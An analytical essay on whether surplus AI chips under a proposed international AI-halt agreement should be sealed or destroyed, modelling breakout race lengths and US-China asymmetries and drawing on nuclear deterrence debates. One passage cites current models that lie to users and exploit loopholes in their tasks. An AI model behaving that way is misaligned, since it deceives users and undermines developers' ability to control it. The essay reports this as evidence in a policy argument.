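# Stored or destroyed AI chips: what happens when an agreement collapses, is rebuilt and collapses again

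## Sealed stocks, destroyed stocks and the agreements proposed for AI chips

An AI chip is a processor specialised for training and running AI models. An international agreement to halt or slow AI development would probably limit what states may do with these chips, and a strict limit would leave states with more of them than they could lawfully use. They could store the surplus under seal or destroy it. Neither sealed nor destroyed chips are used while every state keeps the agreement, but a state that breaks it could put sealed chips back into use, whereas it would have to replace destroyed ones.

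Suppose two states, A and B, have each put 100,000 surplus chips into a declared warehouse, switched off, with seals on the racks and foreign inspectors on site. A then sends the inspectors home and starts reconnecting its chips, and B finds out almost at once. B can protest and wait, if it thinks A wants a concession more than a race. It can reconnect its own chips, which would leave little of the agreement. It can impose sanctions, or try to disable A's chips before they have done much computing. All of these take time, and B doesn't know how much time it has, because it doesn't know how much computing A still needs.

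Now suppose that A and B had put the same chips through an industrial shredder while the inspectors watched. To resume, A would have to divert chips from permitted work, bring out a reserve it had hidden from the inspectors, or make new ones. If A had to make them, B might have years to react. But B would have no stored chips to retrieve either, so if A had hidden a reserve and B had not, B could not respond quickly in kind and would be more exposed than if the chips had been sealed in storage.

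A breakout is a state's open or secret move to resume forbidden AI development before others can stop it. The word comes from nuclear arms control, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses it in nearly this sense. A restart is the return of forbidden computing after a breakout, whether on reopened stocks or newly made chips. The response lag is the time between state A's decision to restart and state B's. The race length is the time from a state's decision to restart until it has done enough computing to reach the capability the agreement was meant to prevent.

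An agreement has collapsed when its main members no longer keep to its limits. A breakout doesn't have to end in collapse, since A might back down after a week of sanctions. Rebuilding means negotiating and enforcing a new agreement after a collapse.

A cascade is easy to confuse with a repetition. In a cascade, several states restart during a single collapse. A's restart leads B to restart, and then perhaps C and D, possibly all within a few weeks. A repetition is a series of collapses over time, and it doesn't need a third state. A and B might let their agreement fail, rebuild it two years later and see it fail again. A sealed stock could make a cascade faster and still have a quite different effect on whether the same states can rebuild their agreement.

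### Why the proposals count chips

Training an AI model means adjusting its billions of internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Engineers measure that arithmetic in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly a single addition or multiplication. The total is the model's training compute. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, which can do about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. An H100-equivalent is that much computing power from any make of chip.

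Compute is only one ingredient of AI progress, but the others are harder to store securely. Algorithms spread through papers and the people who know them. Trained models are files, and developers have already released many of them for anyone to download. Chips are expensive physical objects, and a frontier training run needs thousands of them in one place, drawing a lot of power.

They also come from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and Scher and colleagues think that only two or three of its fabs (chip factories) support the process used to make most AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines those fabs depend on. China's domestic chip industry is a growing exception.

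Chips are harder to count when they are in smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues consider a data centre with 100,000 chips easy to find, and one with 10,000 probably easy too. They say it is unclear how easily one with 1,000 could be found, and they expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find.

According to the proposal, 16 H100s running 8-bit operations at half their peak speed would need two years to do 10²⁴ FLOP, the proposal's threshold for banning a training run outright. At the same efficiency, a hidden cluster of 1,000 would take less than twelve days. The 100,000 chips in A's warehouse, once running, would take less than three hours.

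Crossing that line is a violation, but it would not by itself give A a dangerous system. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, took about three times as much compute as the line allows, and nobody knows what scale of training would produce the capabilities the line is meant to prevent. So these figures show only how quickly A could use a stock to break the rule, and the race length could be far longer.

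The race would also be shorter if AI research continued while the chips were sealed. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability about threefold each year. At that rate, a stock sealed for two years could produce capabilities that would have required nine times as many chips when it was sealed. This is why their proposal restricts AI research as well as chips. The stock's effective size stays roughly constant only if the research restriction, the harder of the two, holds.

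### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit whose researchers argue that building superintelligence with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their November 2025 draft sets out treaty language article by article, with notes on the reasoning. They don't expect governments to sign it soon, and they call its numbers best guesses.

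The United States and China would lead the coalition and be the first two members of its Executive Council. A technical body under the council would track chips and set inspection methods day to day. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would stop. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no approval.

The agreement would require any set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing power, about $500,000 worth at 2025 prices, to be kept in a facility declared by its government. Members would have 120 days after the agreement enters into force to find these clusters, move them where necessary and submit a register of types, quantities and serial numbers, which they would update at least every 90 days. Moving chips afterwards would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. Fabs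 would also be monitored, and the council could cap yearly chip production so that a member that later withdrew would not leave with a large stock.

Under the draft, a company could keep running its existing models for customers in its own building, with inspectors watching. The draft also allows for exemptions, for example for self-driving cars and medical technology.

Under one paragraph of the proposed agreement, broken, surplus or decommissioned chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction. Members may not destroy chips without oversight, or salvage or resell the parts without permission. Without these rules, a government could write off 10,000 chips as scrap and move them to a basement. If chips are shredded without witnesses, B cannot tell whether they were destroyed or stolen.

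### In use, sealed or destroyed

Under such an agreement a chip could be in monitored use, sealed or destroyed.

A chip in monitored use does permitted work, and inspectors have some way of checking that it does nothing else. The methods in the MIRI draft include cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and rerunning declared jobs to see whether the results match. Monitored use preserves the chip's economic value. It also leaves the chip plugged in, cooled and wired to thousands of others, so a state that expelled the inspectors could probably start forbidden training sooner than if its chips were in a warehouse. Scher and colleagues list some measures that could slow this, such as bandwidth limits between chips and remote shutoff. They estimate that the more robust kinds of on-chip control need two to five years of development.

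A sealed chip still works but is kept powered off in declared storage, under seals, cameras or inspectors. Only one provision in the draft comes close to this. If the technical body judges that its methods can't rule out forbidden use, the hardware must be powered off, and inspectors must keep verifying that it stays off. The provision is a fallback for hardware that nobody can yet monitor well, not a plan for holding a large surplus for ten years, and it doesn't specify how long the hardware would stay off. The duration matters because AI chips typically have a working life of only a few years. A long-sealed stock falls behind newer chips wherever fabs keep running, but if production has stopped everywhere, old chips are the only ones a state has.

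A destroyed chip is permanently unusable, and a certificate records that inspectors watched its destruction. The draft leaves the approved destruction methods to an annex that nobody has written.

The MIRI draft relies mainly on monitoring chips that remain in use. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that allowing chips to exist makes a breakout quick, and that decommissioning both the chips and the supply chain could extend a rebuild to a decade or more. They still chose to allow the chips, to balance safety, political viability and the value of existing AI, and they are optimistic that strong verification and the will to enforce the agreement would stop "rogue states".

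That answer fits a small violator better than it fits A or B. If A is one of the two states on the Executive Council, the council cannot act against it, because every proactive decision needs consensus. The draft lets each power verify and enforce in parallel, and gathering chips into known sites makes them easier to watch and, as a last resort, to disable. But B would be acting alone against an equal, and what it could do would depend heavily on the condition of its own chips.

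The outcome also depends on states other than the United States and China. Scher and colleagues expect that a halt by those two without global enforcement would last only until the next closest developer caught up, likely in a couple of years.

### Where the talks stand in December 2026

The United States and China, which would have to lead any such agreement, are talking about AI, but their talks are at a much earlier stage. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for incidents. The White House called this a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had adopted the term, but *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls it a dialogue on artificial intelligence. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan,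 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. It also quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

On November 10, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) reports that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development. President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to keep the American lead, according to the same outlet's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

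Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters via AsiaOne, 2026). In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to stay under human control. Neither account mentions an agreed limit on chips or training. Nine days later, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how even the military understanding would work. The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

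Governments already try to limit rivals' stocks of AI chips, but through unilateral export controls rather than agreements. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The agreement between A and B would have to limit the American stock as well, and nothing in the autumn's talks comes close to that.

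No chip limit is in force, and there is no record of one collapsing. The available evidence comes from draft agreements, mathematical models and history, and none of it is very strong. A draft like MIRI's shows which rules people have thought of and where the gaps are, but not how a frightened government would behave. Researchers can use simple models to work out what follows from a given response lag or race length, but for chips the most important inputs are guesses.

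Arms control offers precedents, including regimes that stored some equipment and destroyed the rest. Scher and colleagues cite many treaties, but rightly warn that a precedent can show a mechanism is feasible without showing that it will work for AI. These precedents are also an imperfect guide to choosing between storage and destruction, because a missile is dangerous as soon as it leaves storage, whereas a chip has to run for some time before it produces anything, and a rival can still act during that time.

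## What a state gains by restarting first

How long a rival has to act depends on how many chips the first state can get running, how soon it can do so, and how much computing it needs. A simple model of two states, A and B, combines these three factors. The model is only an illustration because most of its inputs are guesses, so it is more useful for identifying which inputs matter than for predicting dates.

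Under a storage rule, each state has S sealed chips, which all run after a reopening period of r months. Under a destruction rule, neither state has chips to reopen. Each state's fabs deliver nothing for f months, then P new chips a month. One chip does c FLOP a month, and a state needs C FLOP to reach the forbidden capability. State B decides to restart D months after state A does.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
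|---|---|---|
| C | total computing needed | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| c | computing one chip does in a month | 1.04 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| S | sealed chips held by each state | 1 million |
| r | reopening delay | 2 months |
| f | delay before fabs deliver | 18 months |
| P | monthly output after that | 50,000 chips |
| D | response lag | 3 months |

The value of c is the compute an H100 performs in a month at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. A million H100s is a modest stock by current standards. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million H100-equivalents in 2025. Two months for reopening is consistent with Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, which says newly delivered chips can take weeks or months to become operational. The 18-month figure is based on the assumption that the agreement closed the fabs or turned them over to other products. The least certain number is C, which is about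 3,000 times the compute used for DeepSeek-V3.

With a sealed stock, A does nothing for r months and then S·c of computing every month. It therefore needs C/(S·c) months of running time, and the race length is

r + C/(S·c) = 2 + 9.6 ≈ 12 months.

With a destroyed stock, the chips arrive gradually. After u months of deliveries A has P·u chips, so its computing speed rises in a straight line from zero to P·u·c. The total it has done is the area of the triangle under that line, ½·P·c·u². Setting this equal to C and solving for u gives a race length of

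f + √(2C/(P·c)) = 18 + 19.6 ≈ 38 months.

Both formulas leave out chips in permitted use, hidden chips and chips bought abroad. The first also leaves out new production, which makes no difference in the example because A finishes six months before its fabs would deliver any new chips.

### Two equal states

If the states are equal, B follows the same schedule as A, D months later. When D is three, B reaches by month 33 whatever total A had reached by month 30. This is true whether the chips were sealed or destroyed, so the choice of rule doesn't change the first mover's lead in time.

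The rules do change the length of the race. A three-month lead is 26% of the race if the chips were sealed and 8% if they were destroyed. With sealed chips, A's stock has already been running for a month when B decides to respond. A has done about a tenth of the work and will finish in less than nine months. If the chips were destroyed, A has no new ones at that point, won't have any for another 15 months, and is almost three years from finishing. B can use that time to build up its own production, organise sanctions or negotiate, and A's government may change its mind or lose power.

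Despite the 8% figure, the race is only slightly closer at the end if the chip stocks were destroyed. When A finishes, B has done 72% of the necessary computing, compared with 69% if the stocks were sealed. Chips made after a restart accumulate, so a state does most of its computing in the final months, which B has yet to reach. Destruction therefore helps B a lot if it hopes to stop A, but hardly helps it catch up.

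B would also have more time to react if the chips had been destroyed. It might hesitate longer over a fab that A is refitting, which could have an innocent purpose, than over a broken seal. But even if D grew to nine months, it would be 24% of the race after destruction, a slightly smaller share than three months is of the race with sealed chips.

Doubling the sealed stock cuts the race from 12 months to about 7. If the chips have been destroyed, doubling fab output cuts the race only from 38 months to 32, because f is unchanged and the remaining time is divided by √2. (Training on 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast, would have the same effects, since it doubles c.) After destruction, negotiators who want a long race should therefore care more about how long the fabs would take to start delivering again than about how much they could eventually make.

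### When the follower starts too late

If the race length is shorter than D, A finishes before B has decided to respond. For this to happen in the worked example, B would have to ignore a reopened stock for almost a year, which is hard to imagine if B's inspectors were at the warehouse.

C could more easily be too high. If A needed only 10²⁷ FLOP, the sealed race would last just under three months, and A would finish about when B made its decision. The destroyed race would still last 24 months. However small C becomes, the race can't be shorter than r with sealed stocks or f with destroyed ones, which are two months and eighteen months in the example.

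C could turn out smaller for several reasons. The capability might be easier to reach than expected. A might have kept a strong model that it can train further instead of starting again. Algorithms may also improve, including between one collapse and the next.

B can lose its chance to compete even if it decides in time, because its chips take r months to reopen. If A's chips need less than D months of running time, A finishes before B's chips start running. With a million chips on each side and a three-month lag, this happens whenever C is below about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, a bit less than a third of the value in the example. So little is known about C that it could plausibly be that low.

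### American and Chinese stocks and fabs

The United States and China are far from equal. If the chips were stored under seal, the state that held more of them has the advantage and can overtake a rival that restarted first. If they were destroyed, the advantage goes to the state whose fabs deliver new ones sooner and in greater numbers.

According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. The gap is growing. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same research, puts the American share of new compute at 78% in the first half of 2026. According to the same report, China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

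Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total and 3% of the world's. That implies about 2 million in China and 22 million worldwide, so a 72% share of the world total is about 16 million. The figure for China is uncertain because the 90% range for smuggled chips runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If China wanted credit for all of its chips under a storage rule, it would have to declare the smuggled ones too.

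Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips in 2026, equivalent to 23 million H100s. It expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is about 1.9 million H100-equivalents a month for Nvidia and 73,000 for Huawei.

The table shows the model's results with these figures and with C, c, r and f unchanged. It counts Nvidia's output as American and Huawei's as Chinese, and excludes other makers.

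| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock at end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 16 million | 2 million |
| Race length if all of it is sealed | 2.6 months | 6.8 months |
| Monthly output in 2026 (H100-equivalents) | 1.9 million | 73,000 |
| Race length if all of it is destroyed | 21 months | 34 months |

If China restarts first and the chips were sealed in storage, the United States still finishes first if it responds within about four months. If the chips were destroyed, it has about 13 months to respond. Under either rule, China gains little by moving first unless the United States is slow to respond.

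Suppose the United States restarts first and China responds three months later. China is worse off if the chips were stored under seal than if they were destroyed, because the American chips would finish before China made its decision. If the chips had been destroyed, China would still lose the race, since its fabs would have been delivering for only a few days when the United States finished. But China would have about 18 months to threaten, bargain or sabotage after making its decision.

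Both rules favour the United States. China might still prefer destruction because of the warning it gives, even though China is further behind in chip production than in chip stocks.

The sealed race lengths are probably too short for both countries. No developer could run 16 million chips at 40% of peak speed on a single project, because the chips are spread across many sites and would spend much of their time waiting for data from one another. China's chips are also in smaller centres. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. But the stocks in the table are a year old. Nvidia's output in 2026 alone slightly exceeds the world's stock at the end of 2025, so an agreement signed now would have to seal or destroy a much larger American surplus.

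Those shares also leave about 18% of the world's compute outside both countries. That is 4 million H100-equivalents, twice the Chinese stock. American cloud companies often build data centres abroad, and a third country would control any warehouse on its territory, whoever owned the chips.

The output figures depend even more on other countries. Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but Taiwan packages nearly all of the world's advanced AI chips, as 何 notes. If China blockaded the island, or if Taiwan refused to help with a breakout, the United States would have to build capacity for the missing steps elsewhere. Its f would then exceed 18 months. If f grew by more than 13 months, China would finish first if both started on the same date.

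China also depends on imports. Many of Huawei's chips in 2026 use stockpiled or smuggled parts, especially high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that supplies an AI chip with data. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its old stockpile this year, and estimates that with only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. At 1% of Nvidia's 2026 output, China's race length after destruction would be about 50 months.

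China's memory supply is growing fast, and Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028. But it also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from almost threefold to ninefold, which would cancel most of China's gain. Huawei plans to respond by stacking layers of logic, but its AI chips won't use this method until 2030. If these forecasts are right, a destruction rule will favour the United States at least until then, provided it can still use Taiwan's factories.

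If fabs in both countries had stayed open, the delay f could be a few months instead of 18, and it would also differ between the two countries. Tom's Hardware, citing JP Morgan estimates, reports that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Huawei chip, while TSMC takes about three for similar technology. The United States would then gain another five months on China.

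Negotiators could remove the imbalance in sealed stocks by having each state seal the same number of chips and destroy the rest. If each kept 2 million, both would have a race length of 6.8 months, though that might not deter a breakout. Equalising fabs would be much harder, because the United States would have to give up most of its access to the world's best factories or help China build better ones. I doubt either government would find the second option easier to win support for than the first.

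### Whether being first pays

In the model so far, a state wants to finish first. That is reasonable if the winner gets a powerful tool, but not if the winner can't control the technology it builds. In that case, A's three-month lead only means that A causes a disaster three months earlier than B would have.

Scher and colleagues think this is where current methods lead. They argue that developers don't write an AI's goals by hand and can't reliably inspect or adjust them. As evidence, they point to current models that lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. Many researchers are less pessimistic. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That share is alarming,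 but most respondents put the chance below 10%.

State A may still race even if it takes the danger seriously. Let p be the chance that whoever builds the technology can control it, V what A gains by being first, W what A loses by being second, and L what everyone loses if the technology escapes control.

If A is sure that B will go ahead anyway, A faces the loss L with probability 1 − p whether it races or not. That loss therefore doesn't affect the comparison, and racing looks better by p·(V + W), which is positive even if p is tiny. If A expects B to hold back, racing is better only when p·V is greater than (1 − p)·L. If the disaster would be nine times as bad as winning is good, p has to be above 90%.

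So A's decision depends largely on what it expects B to do. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem and give the example of Elon Musk, who has indicated that he joined the race partly because he believed it would happen without him. But a closer race would probably give both states less time to make their systems safe, which the argument for racing overlooks by assuming that A's decision to race leaves p unchanged. A's restart might also provoke a rival that would otherwise have waited.

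People can believe that AI might end in catastrophe and still believe that their side should build it first. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, writes that "democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI development and deployment". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI goes catastrophically wrong at 10–25%, according to Scher and colleagues. President Trump has been reluctant to add guardrails for fear of losing the American lead, which suggests that the belief in being first has some influence on governments too. An agreement therefore can't rely on states to hold back from racing just because the prize might be worthless.

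A short lead might not help a state much, even if the technology is controllable. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up if the United States stopped, and a lead of that size has not enabled American companies to shut Chinese ones out. A three-month lead could matter much more if the new system could do AI research and quickly build a better successor. Scher and colleagues think this feedback loop might produce substantially superhuman AI in months or a few years. If it took years, B would start its own loop long before A's finished. If it took two months, A's would finish before B could start, under either a storage rule or a destruction rule.

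## Whether equal ability to restart deters a breakout

In the example of two equal states, A keeps its three-month lead under both a storage rule and a destruction rule. The best argument for storage is that A would never start a breakout. If B can reopen its stock as fast as A can, A has little to gain by going first, so both states leave their chips sealed. The idea is much older than AI chips. Advocates of abolishing nuclear weapons have to explain what would stop a state from rebuilding them, and one answer is that its rivals would rebuild theirs too.

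### Deterrence without weapons

In *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, Ford (2010) traces the idea to the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, an American plan to put the world's most dangerous nuclear plants under an international authority. That authority could not have defended a plant against the host government, so the planners wanted to spread the plants among the major powers. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others could seize theirs, and "the act of seizure need not place them at a disadvantage".

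Jonathan Schell, an American writer and disarmament campaigner, gave the idea its best-known form in *The Abolition* (1984). Nobody can erase the knowledge of how to make a nuclear bomb, and Schell thought this knowledge could protect a ban. He proposed "weaponless deterrence", in which "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". States would give up their weapons but keep regulated preparations for making them again, so a state that cheated would soon face other nuclear powers.

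Michael Mazarr's version, "virtual nuclear arsenals", kept more of the weapon. In a book he edited in 1997, he proposed that states partly dismantle their weapons, for instance by removing the warheads from the missiles, and store the components. Each state could then threaten to rebuild a few dozen weapons within days or weeks.

Sealing chips in storage resembles Mazarr's plan, and destroying them while keeping the fabs resembles Schell's. In principle, states with equal ability to restart could deter each other under either rule. Storage lets B respond to a breakout in months rather than years, which probably makes its threat to respond more credible.

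Ford had been the US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation under George W. Bush. His study calls the idea "countervailing reconstitution": a state deliberately keeps the capacity to make nuclear weapons fairly quickly if another state begins to. Applied to A and B, the argument has five premises:

1. B sees A's restart in time to respond.
2. B can restart about as fast as A.
3. B's ability to restart survives an attack.
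4. Once B has matched A, A has gained nothing worth the trouble.
5. Both states know all this before A decides.

### Schelling and Waltz

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped Cold War thinking about deterrence, had doubted since a 1962 article that a disarmed world would be calm. His *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) treats "having the bomb" as a question of how many weapons a government could produce by what date. The United States took about five years to build its first two, whereas India might now need a few weeks or less.

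If a major war looked likely, every responsible government would have to assume that the others were rebuilding their nuclear weapons, and would hurry to rebuild its own. Schelling wrote that "whoever gets the first few weapons will coerce or preempt". That government could bomb its rivals' nuclear facilities to keep its monopoly, or threaten to bomb them unless they let its inspectors in.

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who thought nuclear weapons helped keep the peace, attacked Schell's slogan. In Waltz (1997), *Thoughts About Virtual Nuclear Arsenals*, a chapter of Mazarr's book that Ford quotes at length, he argued that factories can't deter factories and that only the weapons they make can. Secure retaliatory forces had removed the temptation to move first, and Waltz expected virtual arsenals to bring it back.

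Mazarr replied that states were very unlikely to adopt plans for firing weapons as soon as they had reassembled them. Ford sees no basis for this confidence, since a state with a brief monopoly could have strong reasons to use it regardless of its plans. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command systems, argued that the weapons already back on alert would stabilize the rest of the crisis. Ford calls this an astonishing concession, because it implies that ready weapons are safer than dismantled ones.

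Bollfrass (2009) gives a better reply in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, arguing that a handful of bombs can destroy cities but wars usually end when armies lose. Sherman burned Atlanta in the American Civil War, yet the Confederacy fought on until Union forces had surrounded its armies. A government would therefore weigh the consequences before rearming, and would also face enforcement rules that the great powers had set up when they disarmed.

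A simpler reply for chips is that Schelling's scenario depends on the first few weapons being useful immediately, and the first few chips are not. In the worked example, A has to run a million chips for 9.6 months before it has the forbidden capability. If A reopens its warehouse a week before B does, it has nothing new to threaten B with that week.

### Noticing a restart and keeping up with it

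Governments sometimes prefer to overlook violations. David Kay, a former weapons inspector who also contributed to Mazarr's book, pointed to Allied inspectors who ignored German breaches of the Treaty of Versailles. He expected the same in a world of virtual arsenals, because acknowledging a violation would force leaders to make unpleasant choices.

Sealed chips should make this kind of denial harder, since a broken seal is less ambiguous than a refitted fab. Some cases would still be unclear. Ford notes that states would need to rehearse rearmament to stay good at it, and that a rehearsal could look like the real thing. Similarly, the owner of a sealed stock would want to switch on some of the chips occasionally, since the only way to be sure a chip has survived years of storage is to run it. The two states could hold these tests on the same day with inspectors present.

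Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist, worried even more about secret reserves. A dozen hidden warheads hardly matter when two states have thousands each, but they could be decisive if nobody else has any. Kahn therefore thought complete disarmament would need a violation rate of practically zero. Schelling cites Charles Glaser's *The Instability of Small Numbers Revisited* (2008) as one of the few analyses to openly question the goal of abolition.

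Small numbers of chips are much less dangerous. In the worked example, 10,000 hidden H100s would need 80 years to do 10²⁸ FLOP, and 100,000 would need eight. This is reassuring only if 10²⁸ FLOP is roughly the amount required. If 10²⁷ were enough, the 100,000 chips would finish in under ten months.

A state may find it harder to match a rival's rearmament than to detect it. Mazarr himself thought unequal reaction times were perhaps the most serious problem with virtual arsenals, and he worried that dictatorships might rearm faster because no legislature could obstruct them. James Acton, a physicist at the Carnegie Endowment, gave an example in a 2010 paper with Edward Ifft and John McLaughlin. Russia continually remakes its warheads, while the United States maintains the ones it has already built. Russia could therefore probably make far more plutonium cores a year, which the three men called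 "strategically problematic".

Ford expects such differences to produce an arms race in the speed of rearmament, with states choosing warhead designs because they are quick to assemble. He finds it very hard to imagine a treaty that equalised those speeds, since it would have to cover secret designs and military procedures. By contrast, Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, looks for the conditions under which states would have little reason to rearm out of fear that an adversary might.

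Chips meet some of those conditions better than warheads do. They are mostly commercial products with published specifications, so A and B could agree to seal the same number of H100-equivalents and inspectors could count them. The reopening delay would be harder to equalise. If A secretly left its racks wired together and could reopen in two weeks instead of two months, it would gain about six weeks. That gain is tolerable in a 12-month race, but if the capability needed only 10²⁷ FLOP, it would cut A's race from nearly three months to about six weeks. An agreement could reduce this advantage by requiring both states to store chips away from any data centre and without their cables.

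Algorithms are a worse problem, because inspectors can't count them. Suppose A's researchers secretly find a way to reach the capability with a third of the computing. A's race length falls to about five months while B's stays at twelve, although their warehouses hold identical stocks. B might not know it has fallen behind. Equal sealed stocks therefore give the two states an equal ability to restart only if the limits on AI research also hold.

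### The incentive to attack a sealed stock

Almost everyone who has studied virtual arsenals agrees that they must be able to survive an attack. If A can destroy B's means of rearming, B's threat to match A is worthless, and in a crisis A has a reason to strike before B starts rearming. Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966), excerpted in Isegoria's *The worst military confrontation ...* (2026), that nuclear facilities would be the overriding objective in a war between disarmed states, "like the king in chess". Each side would try to protect its own facilities and wreck the enemy's, perhaps with commandos or ordinary explosives.

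Stored weapons are easier to hit. Schelling points out that taking warheads off missiles and storing them centrally reverses decades of work on dispersing them, and that inspection makes it impossible to keep the storage sites secret. Separating warheads from missiles also gives an attacker more ways to disable them. An attacker has to find a submarine at sea to disable its missiles, but if the warhead is in one depot and the missile in another, the attacker can hit either depot or the only road between them.

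A sealed chip stock has the same weaknesses. B can't move or hide a million H100s in a declared warehouse. To use them, B also needs a building, cooling, network equipment and about 700 megawatts of power for the chips alone. Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz, two physicists who are more optimistic about virtual arsenals, suggest burying the essential facilities deep underground. Ford answers that the whole system has to survive, including the links between its parts. Even if B buried its chips, A could still stop them from running by cutting the power lines.

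The table shows what an attack would do to B if both states restarted on the same day with a million sealed chips each. It assumes that B's fabs survive and start delivering after 18 months, as before. A finishes in about 12 months.

| Share of B's stock that survives | B finishes after | A's lead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 12 months | none |
| Half | 21 months | 9 months |
| One tenth | 34 months | 22 months |
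| None | 38 months | 26 months |

If a tenth of B's stock survived, B would finish less than four months sooner than it would with no stock at all. By contrast, if B had 100 warheads and ten survived, it could still destroy ten cities, and A would have to take that into account. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Zero the Best Option?*, Waltz argues that arsenals can shrink to very small numbers without changing military relations between states, provided that each can still retaliate after being struck first. Chips have no such threshold. B needs most of its stock to stay in the race, so A gains something from every rack it destroys.

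A sealed stock might therefore provoke the attack it was meant to deter. Destroying the chips would remove that target, but B's fabs would then become the obvious one, and they are large, fragile and impossible to hide.

Such attacks seem less likely than Schelling feared. He was writing about a world without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agreement would leave the American and Chinese arsenals in place. Bombing a warehouse in the other country could start a nuclear war, and A would be taking that risk for a lead in a race it might not need to run. Sabotage is more plausible. A could damage transformers or tamper with the chips' firmware, and B might not discover the tampering until it tried to reopen. Stocks that a state keeps in a third country would be less well protected.

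The other reason is that B could spread its chips out. Ford (2010), in *Is "Weaponless Deterrence" Possible?*, draws the same lesson for nuclear facilities, although the United States has consolidated its own since the Cold War. If B kept its million chips at 100 sites, A would have to attack ten of them to set B back by about a month. Mazarr warned that verification and survival conflict, perhaps without any solution, but the conflict is milder for chips. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could probably find a cluster of 10,000 chips quite easily, so dispersal on this scale need not prevent verification. Dispersal would cost more in guards and inspectors, and B would lose time gathering the chips again or making distant sites work together.

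B might also attack A's chips once they are running. It doesn't need any sealed chips to do this, and a destruction rule would give it more time.

### Whether matching removes the gain

If A's attack fails or never comes, B reopens its stock and both states race. With nuclear weapons, this might restore the balance. Once B has a few warheads that can survive an attack, A can't use its own without risking retaliation, so A's one-month lead hardly matters unless A used its warheads during that month. A second AI project doesn't restore the balance in this way, because A might use even a short lead to disable B's chips.

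A could also benefit from restarting long before either state has the capability that the agreement forbids. Within weeks, it might train a better hacking model and use it to steal from B or damage B's power grid. Waltz worried about a similar problem with nuclear weapons, a "Hamburg grab", in which an aggressor seizes some territory before its rivals have rebuilt their weapons, then dares them to fight a nuclear war to get it back.

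Some states might not mind if a rival matched them. Ford notes that the argument assumes states want nuclear weapons only to deter other nuclear weapons. A country that wants prestige or fears a neighbour's much stronger army might accept a return to nuclear arsenals on both sides. Governments could likewise want forbidden AI for medicine or economic growth. A would still get those benefits if B had the AI too, so B's threat to match would deter A only from seeking an advantage over B.

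The argument is weakest if the main danger is losing control of the AI. A second nuclear arsenal can at least deter the owner of the first from using it. But if A is building a system that it can't control, B gains no protection by building another.

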